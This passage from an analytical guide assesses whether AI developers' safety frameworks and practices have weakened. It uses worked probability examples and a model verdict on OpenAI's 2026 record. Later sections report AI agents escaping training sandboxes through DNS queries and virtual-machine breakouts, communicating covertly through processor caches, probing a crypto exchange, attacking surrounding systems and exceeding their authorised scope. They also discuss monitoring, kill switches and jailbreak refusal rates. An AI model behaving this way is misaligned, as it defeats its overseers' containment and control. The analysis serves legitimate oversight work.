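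Anthropic also wrote that SB 53 would prevent developers from quietly abandoning such commitments. That protection doesn't cover commitments found only in the voluntary policy. Anthropic announced that it was dropping the promise to pause, but by its own account of the two documents, the law did not require that announcement.

Anthropic has also changed its enforceable document to follow changes in the voluntary one. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and on 24 July Anthropic revised a threshold in the compliance framework to match. This was the framework's third revision in under five months. Anthropic lists the changes, but Zhu found that it had removed the three earlier versions from its website, so outsiders can't check the list against them.

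### Similar changes at other developers

OpenAI made the same division in May 2026. It presents its Frontier Governance Framework as its framework for SB 53, while its Preparedness Framework also covers practices that go beyond the law. The two describe dangerous models in similar terms but differ in what they commit OpenAI to do about them. The Preparedness Framework lists particular safeguards for High cyber capability. The Frontier Governance Framework classifies nearly the same capability as Tier 2 and lists no safeguards specific to it. Instead, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, which it determines itself.

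If the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute were repeated under the new document, a critic who accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 would have to show that the company broke its general promise about acceptable risk, which is much harder than pointing to a missing item on a list. OpenAI published the document three months after the Midas Project's complaint, but it also had European rules to satisfy, so the complaint may not have been the reason.

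Microsoft provides the most direct evidence that the law can lower a written standard. It reduced its promised discussions of the framework from every six months to once a year, and wrote in its changelog that it did so "to align with regulatory obligations". California and the European Code both require a yearly review, so Microsoft lowered its commitment to the legal minimum.

xAI removed its numerical limits in June 2026, six months after breaking such a limit could first lead to a penalty. This is what the legal incentive would predict, but xAI gave no explanation. Its new text also uses the European term "systemic risk", which suggests that it was rewriting the document for Europe.

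Zhu's twelve revisions, however, show no sign of a general rush to weaken frameworks once the law applied. Weakenings made up 78% of changes to existing commitments before 2026 and 72% afterwards. The counts are small and exclude the new compliance documents, where much of the effect may be.

The incentive would largely disappear if someone other than the developer wrote the requirements. Gallagher compares this to accounting, where an independent board writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed a law requiring developers to test for defined risks and show how they had reduced them, with an agency authorized to act on the results. Dean Ball, whom Gallagher cites, objects that the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards.

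### What OpenAI's Preparedness Framework guarantees

If a framework's text can become weaker without any change in practice, how much did the text guarantee in the first place? *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) examines this using affordance theory, which studies what an object makes easier or harder for the people who use it. For example, a speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents it.

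They classified what the framework does for three decision-makers: OpenAI's leadership, its internal Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee. They also compared the risks OpenAI prioritises with 24 categories in a repository of AI risks compiled at MIT.

| Term | Meaning | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Demands | Requires an action that nobody can avoid | Nothing |
| Requests | Asks for an action that people can avoid | Evaluations of biological and chemical, cyber and AI self-improvement capabilities |
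| Encourages | Makes an action more likely | Release of models with "Medium" capability |
| Discourages | Makes an action less likely | Recommendations of extra safeguards for those models |
| Allows | Leaves an action open | The chief executive's rejection of the advisory group's recommendations |
| Refuses | Prevents an action | Any attempt by the advisory group to block the chief executive |

Coggins and colleagues found no demands in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, reasoning that it is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". No company policy could demand anything by that standard, which makes the finding less surprising. They did not systematically study how the law affects the framework, and a legal penalty could turn some of its requests into something closer to demands. However, OpenAI has since offered California a different document, so the Preparedness Framework may remain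 as optional as they found it.

The finding about "Medium" capability is also open to question. OpenAI removed the labels "low" and "medium" in 2025, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It had already released its o1 model with a Medium rating for biological and chemical risks. The edit therefore seems to have recorded existing practice, and "encouragement" overstates its effect. But outsiders can no longer see a model's rating rise from low to medium before it reaches High.

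The finding about the chief executive is more useful because it shows that readers can't assume a promised procedure will restrain the person in charge. The advisory group can recommend safeguards, but leadership can reject them or decide without the group. The board can reverse the decision, but the framework doesn't require it to.

Coggins and colleagues note that OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models for jailbreaks, hallucinations, bias, deception and scheming, among other things, although its framework did not request many of those tests. Their paper's title refers only to the minimum that the framework guarantees. OpenAI can do far more than that, but it can also stop doing the extra work.

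### The case for dropping a rule

A strict rule that nobody will follow can also do harm. A legislator who believes that Anthropic will pause on its own may see less need for a law requiring it to. Williams and Freund preferred withdrawal because they value honesty about a company's constraints.

Another argument comes from Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0. Gallagher quotes him as saying that under the old policy he felt "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not believe this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

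Suppose Birch's testers think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold. If crossing it means writing an extra report, they can declare the threshold crossed and spend a week on the report. But if it means halting development for a year, managers will want more tests and a narrower reading of the definition. The stricter rule may then fail to produce a pause and leave the public with less accurate information about the model.

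OpenAI's uneven caution over GPT-5.3-Codex fits this account, since admitting that the model had long-range autonomy would have required safeguards that OpenAI lacked. OpenAI's poor tests for autonomy could also explain the unevenness.

Karnofsky was defending a change he had promoted, and outsiders can't observe the pressure he felt. If he is right, Anthropic should now be more willing to admit that its models have dangerous capabilities, and readers can check its Risk Reports for such admissions. His argument also supports the alternative of keeping the burdensome rule and letting an outside evaluator decide when a model has crossed the threshold.

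The two arguments cover only some kinds of weakening.

| Kind of weakening | Example | Does honesty justify it? | Does pressure on declarations justify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a response that the developer can't or won't carry out | Anthropic's promise to pause | Yes, if the developer explains the change | Yes |
| Relaxing a rule that the developer easily meets | Alder's testing interval | No, because the old rule was accurate | No |
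| Relaxing a rule that the developer could meet with more effort | Birch's testing interval | Only partly, because it could admit the breach and improve | No, because the rule applies whatever the tests find |
| Removing a number from a threshold | DeepMind's "2x" | No, because readers learn less | No, because a vague threshold is easier to deny crossing |
| Leaving details out of the enforceable document | The compliance frameworks | No, if the developer still follows them | Only if those details include a very costly response |

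A developer can't justify a change on grounds of honesty if it leaves that change out of its own account. In 2023 Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling" of its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced this with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not yet ready. Until 2026 it also kept a narrower promise to pause training. Zhu found no mention of the softer wording in Anthropic's account of the 2024 revision, in which the company said it was maintaining its commitment.

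## Weighing the evidence and stating a verdict

When a developer weakens a safety commitment, readers have reason to suspect that the developer is now doing less safety work. That reason is weaker if developers often weaken commitments without doing less.

### How far a weakening should move a reader

Zhu found that 75% of changes to existing commitments were weakenings, so suppose that developers changed 1,000 commitments and weakened 750 of them. Suppose also that practice worsened for 300 of the 1,000 (30%), and that developers weakened the text of 270 of those 300 (90%). Nobody has measured the 30% or the 90%. Practice then worsened for 270 of the 750 weakened commitments and stayed the same or improved for the other 480. Under these assumptions, learning that a commitment was weakened raises the chance that practice worsened from 30% to 36%.

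If developers had weakened only 350 of the 1,000, with the other assumptions unchanged, 80 of those weakenings would be harmless, and the chance would be 270 in 350, or 77%.

| Out of 1,000 changed commitments | If 75% are weakenings | If 35% are weakenings |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker text, worse practice | 270 | 270 |
| Weaker text, practice the same or better | 480 | 80 |
| Other change, worse practice | 30 | 30 |
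| Other change, practice the same or better | 220 | 620 |
| Chance of worse practice after a weakening | 36% | 77% |
| Chance of worse practice after another change | 12% | 5% |

When most changes are weakenings, a commitment that wasn't weakened is more informative than one that was, because it lowers the chance that practice declined from 30% to 12%. The guess that 90% of declines come with a weaker text hardly affects the result. Even if all of them did, the chance of a decline after a weakening would rise only to 300 in 750, or 40%. The starting guess of 30% matters much more. If it were 10%, a weakening would raise the chance only to 12%.

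Suppose an outside tester then examines the practice behind one of the 750 weakened commitments, and the result is favourable with probability 0.2 if practice worsened and 0.7 if it did not. Of the 270 commitments with worse practice, 54 would get a favourable result, as would 336 of the other 480. After a favourable result, the chance that practice worsened is therefore 54 in 390, or about 14%. After an unfavourable result, it is 60%. Either result changes the estimate much more than the weaker text did.

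### When the evidence is not independent

The calculation assumes that the test is independent, meaning its result depends on the developer's practice and not on the wording of the framework. A second favourable test with the same probabilities would lower the chance from 14% to about 4% if it were separate from the first, but a news story about the first test would leave the chance at 14%.

A developer can also influence the result, for example by choosing which model version the tester gets. If that raises the probability of a favourable result when practice has worsened from 0.2 to 0.6, the chance that practice has worsened is still about 33% after a favourable result, almost what it was before the test. A compliance review is also not independent if it checks practice only against the new, weaker text.

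OpenAI's posts about its safeguards in August, September and November 2026 all come from the same company, and most press coverage of them repeats the same information. A reader who counts each post and article as independent evidence will become much too confident.

### How economists classify exchange rates

Economists have had the same problem with governments that declare one currency policy and follow another. A government may announce that it lets its currency float, with the market setting the exchange rate, and then intervene to keep the rate steady.

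In *Fear of Floating* (2002), Guillermo Calvo and Carmen Reinhart compared countries' declared exchange-rate policies with monthly exchange-rate data. The US dollar, which floats in practice, moved by less than 2.5% against the German mark in about 59% of months. Among countries that said they floated freely, exchange rates stayed within that range in about 79% of months on average. Many of these countries were emerging economies that faced larger shocks than the United States, so their currencies should have moved more. Calvo and Reinhart concluded that many governments were limiting exchange-rate movements.

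A steady exchange rate may also mean only that the currency was under no pressure. In *Classifying Exchange Rate Regimes* (2005), Eduardo Levy-Yeyati and Federico Sturzenegger therefore also measured changes in central banks' foreign currency reserves. If the rate barely moves while the reserves swing widely, the bank is defending the rate. If the rate moves a lot and the reserves don't, the currency floats. When neither moved much, they classified the case as inconclusive.

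The same approach works for safety frameworks. A reader can classify the developer's practice before reading the framework, then compare the two. The most useful evidence comes from times when the developer had to give something up to keep a safeguard, or when an attacker was testing it. A developer whose models have never been dangerous enough to need a safeguard belongs in the inconclusive group, even if its record looks good.

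The economists had better data, though, because central banks publish comparable monthly figures. AI developers publish no regular series of test dates or blocked attacks, so two careful readers can classify the same developer differently.

### Three meanings of "less safe"

A developer can keep its safeguards exactly as they were and still create more risk, because its next model is more capable. For misuse, a simple version of the relationship is:

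remaining risk = attempts × share that get past the safeguards × expected harm from each success

Suppose Alder's filters stop 90% of dangerous requests this year and next, but next year's model makes each successful request twice as harmful. The remaining risk doubles even though Alder's work and filters haven't changed. To keep the risk at this year's level, Alder would have to stop 95% of dangerous requests.

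A verdict has to specify whether "less safe" refers to the developer's effort, the strength of its safeguards or the remaining risk. OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026, show how much these three can differ.

| Meaning | What to measure | OpenAI's evidence on Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Staff, time and computing power spent on safety | Its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks |
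| Safeguards | How often they stop an attack or an unauthorised action | Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Remaining risk | The harm still likely after the safeguards | No published estimate |

The share of requests that Astra did not refuse was 8.5%, about a fifth of the earlier 41%. If each successful request could do more than about five times as much harm with Astra as before, the remaining risk from these requests would have risen despite the better safeguard. The actual risks are harder to compare because OpenAI has other layers of protection and chose the test requests itself.

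Nobody has published a figure for the harm, but Astra's abilities grew a great deal. OpenAI reported that Astra built a working attack on a hardened browser from previously unknown flaws. A specialised model from November, GPT-6 Cyber, found 81 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla, the browser's developer, classified as high severity, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Mozilla's classification is useful evidence of what the model can do because it came from outside OpenAI, but it isn't evidence about the safeguards.

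### OpenAI's weaker text

By Zhu's count, OpenAI's April 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework weakened 30 existing commitments and strengthened two. Because nearly all the changes were weakenings, knowing that a particular commitment was weakened barely helps identify where practice got worse. Even if every decline in practice came with a weakening, the estimated chance of a decline on a weakened commitment would rise only from 30% to 32%. The lopsided total might justify a starting estimate above 30% for OpenAI as a whole, but any further change to the estimate has to come from evidence about each commitment.

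**Access for outside testers.** OpenAI promised continued access in 2023, but it now decides whether a release "warrants deeper testing" and then works with third parties "when available and feasible". It has since kept working with government testers and, in November 2026, admitted four outside organisations under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its practice therefore seems no weaker than before and may be stronger. But even Transluce's six-week assessment is unlikely to produce results before the end of December.

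OpenAI announced in 2025 that it would "deprioritize" safety drills in favour of continuous red-teaming, in which people or AI agents attack a system to find its weaknesses. It did a great deal of red-teaming in 2026. But drills also test whether staff and equipment respond properly in an emergency, and that September OpenAI's kill switch failed when a model escaped (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026). A drill might have revealed the fault. The number of drills OpenAI ran before and after the revision is not public, so a decline is plausible but unproven.

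An exception lets OpenAI lower its safeguards in response to a less careful competitor, but only if it publicly acknowledges doing so. It made no such acknowledgement when it explained Astra's safeguards, so it has probably not used the exception.

**Deciding that a model is safe to release.** OpenAI used to repeat its tests of dangerous abilities after adding safeguards to a model. In 2025 it called this approach flawed and began assessing each safeguard instead. The new method may well be better, since a model that refuses a test question might still answer a cleverly worded one. But it relies on OpenAI to judge whether the risk is "sufficiently" minimised, and outsiders have no score to check that judgement against. The public also does not know what OpenAI's safety advisers, whom the chief executive can overrule, recommended for Astra. The best evidence about this commitment is what OpenAI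 released and withheld in 2026.

### What OpenAI released and held back

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after rating it Critical for cybersecurity, but limited its strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Ordinary subscribers were to get the model within days. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed.

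The limit therefore restricted some of Astra's abilities, not who could use the model. For the public, refusals and filters enforce it, so a good enough jailbreak could bypass it. It was still a real sacrifice for OpenAI, which admitted that the limit would block some legitimate work on fixing vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). By 5 November OpenAI was widening access again, giving GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers and planning to offer it within weeks to every approved customer in its programme for advanced security work. Widening access to vetted defenders fits OpenAI's framework, which lists trust-based access as a safeguard, but it makes the quality of the vetting more important.

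OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is the strongest evidence of caution in OpenAI's 2026 record, because the company acted on a test result and gave up a planned product. But it became public while OpenAI was already under heavy scrutiny for other failures, so it is weaker evidence of what the company would do under less scrutiny.

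The shelving also suggests that a good result for one model, such as Astra, gives little assurance about the next. In a test based on the July attack on Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Yet Astra's planned successor failed to stay within its authorised scope, the same general quality this test measured.

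### The pauses and the repeated escapes

OpenAI promised to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote in the April 2025 framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. Astra reached it without an update, and the framework still describes security controls only for the High level. This does not count as a breach, because OpenAI said only that it expected to make the update. But without the update, outsiders have no published standard for checking Astra's safeguards.

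Whether OpenAI halted in time depends on when its duty to halt began. OpenAI concluded on 7 August that Astra might be Critical, and some Astra training continued after that under stricter controls. It gave its full account of the safeguards on 1 September, the day it confirmed the Critical rating. If the duty began with the confirmed rating, OpenAI complied. If it began on 7 August, OpenAI complied only if it had specified the safeguards by then, perhaps privately, and the public cannot tell whether it had.

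In practice, OpenAI paused twice in 2026. After the July attack it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI admits that its earlier monitoring did not cover every training run and test that used tools. The company extended this monitoring, isolated risky work more strictly and changed its network so that a single break-in should not be enough to reach the internet.

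On 20 September an agent in training escaped anyway. It was working on an information-search task without internet access, but it sent queries to a public chatbot through a service that translates web addresses into the numbers computers use. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, concludes that the August improvements were insufficient. OpenAI stopped all use of its most capable models, and paused their training and testing for 11 days, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

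The September escape was much smaller than the July attack, and OpenAI published a report on it within five days. By then the company had acknowledged dozens of other incidents from before 20 July, including attacks that affected government websites in the United States and Australia. The September count may be incomplete. Kahn reports evidence from Transluce that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September.

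OpenAI restarted training on 1 October without any access to the live internet because of what its own red-teaming had found. After July it had kept a few connections for purposes such as logging, and its agents found vulnerabilities in almost every one of those services, as Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported. Agents also escaped from the virtual machines meant to isolate them, and communicated secretly by manipulating a processor's cache. OpenAI says it has fixed these flaws. Publishing these results makes its account more credible, because a company that was only trying to look careful would gain little from doing so. The results are also a reason to expect further flaws.

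OpenAI has since built a system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Under the August procedure, it aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the activity. The new system shortens only the last step, so stopping an escape could still take much longer than 35 seconds unless OpenAI has also shortened the earlier steps.

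These escapes show that OpenAI's containment was inadequate, but not that it had become worse since April 2025. Agents in 2025 were much less able to find a way out, so the same sandbox might have looked secure then. The later improvements are also easy to reverse, because they are not yet in the framework. OpenAI wrote in May that the framework is meant to reflect its "evolving practices", but by early December the framework was well behind them. OpenAI will restore internet access when better safeguards "justify" it, but Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* points out that the company has not described which safeguards would be good enough.

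### A model verdict

A verdict should give the period it covers and treat each commitment separately. The table compares OpenAI's practice in early December 2026 with its practice before the April 2025 revision, except where it gives another date. The confidence levels are judgments rather than calculated probabilities. High means roughly 85% or more, medium 60% to 85%, and low below 60%.

| Commitment | Text | Practice | Confidence about practice | Missing evidence |
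|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access for outside testers | Weaker | The same or stronger | Medium | What access OpenAI gave before April 2025, and the results of the new assessments |
| Safety drills | Weaker | Unknown | None | Dates and findings of drills, and why the kill switch failed |
| Exception for competitors | Weaker | Probably unused | Medium | Whether OpenAI's safety advisers have considered using it |
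| Safeguards before release | Harder to check | Stronger since July 2026 | Medium | Outside attacks on the version of Astra that customers use |
| Containment during training | Not updated for Critical models | Stronger since July 2026, after serious failures | High for effort, medium for safeguards | An independent test of the offline environment, and a complete list of escapes |

The remaining risk needs a separate judgment. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet cause severe harm in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Seventeen months later it released a model it rated Critical. Safeguards would have had to be almost perfect to keep the risk as low as it was in April 2025, and the escapes show that they fell short of that.

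A short verdict on OpenAI could read:

OpenAI weakened most of the commitments it changed in its safety framework in April 2025 (high confidence), and it had not released a new version by early December 2026. Since July 2026 it has put more effort into safety (high confidence), and its safeguards have probably become stronger (medium confidence). Whether any practice declined between April 2025 and July 2026 is unknown. The remaining risk is higher than in April 2025 (medium confidence), mainly because the models are more capable, and there is little sign that the weaker text caused the increase. The missing evidence includes independent tests of containment and of Astra's released safeguards, dated records of drills and monitoring from before July 2026, and the safety advisers' recommendations on Astra. Another escape from the offline environment would lower confidence that the safeguards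 have improved.
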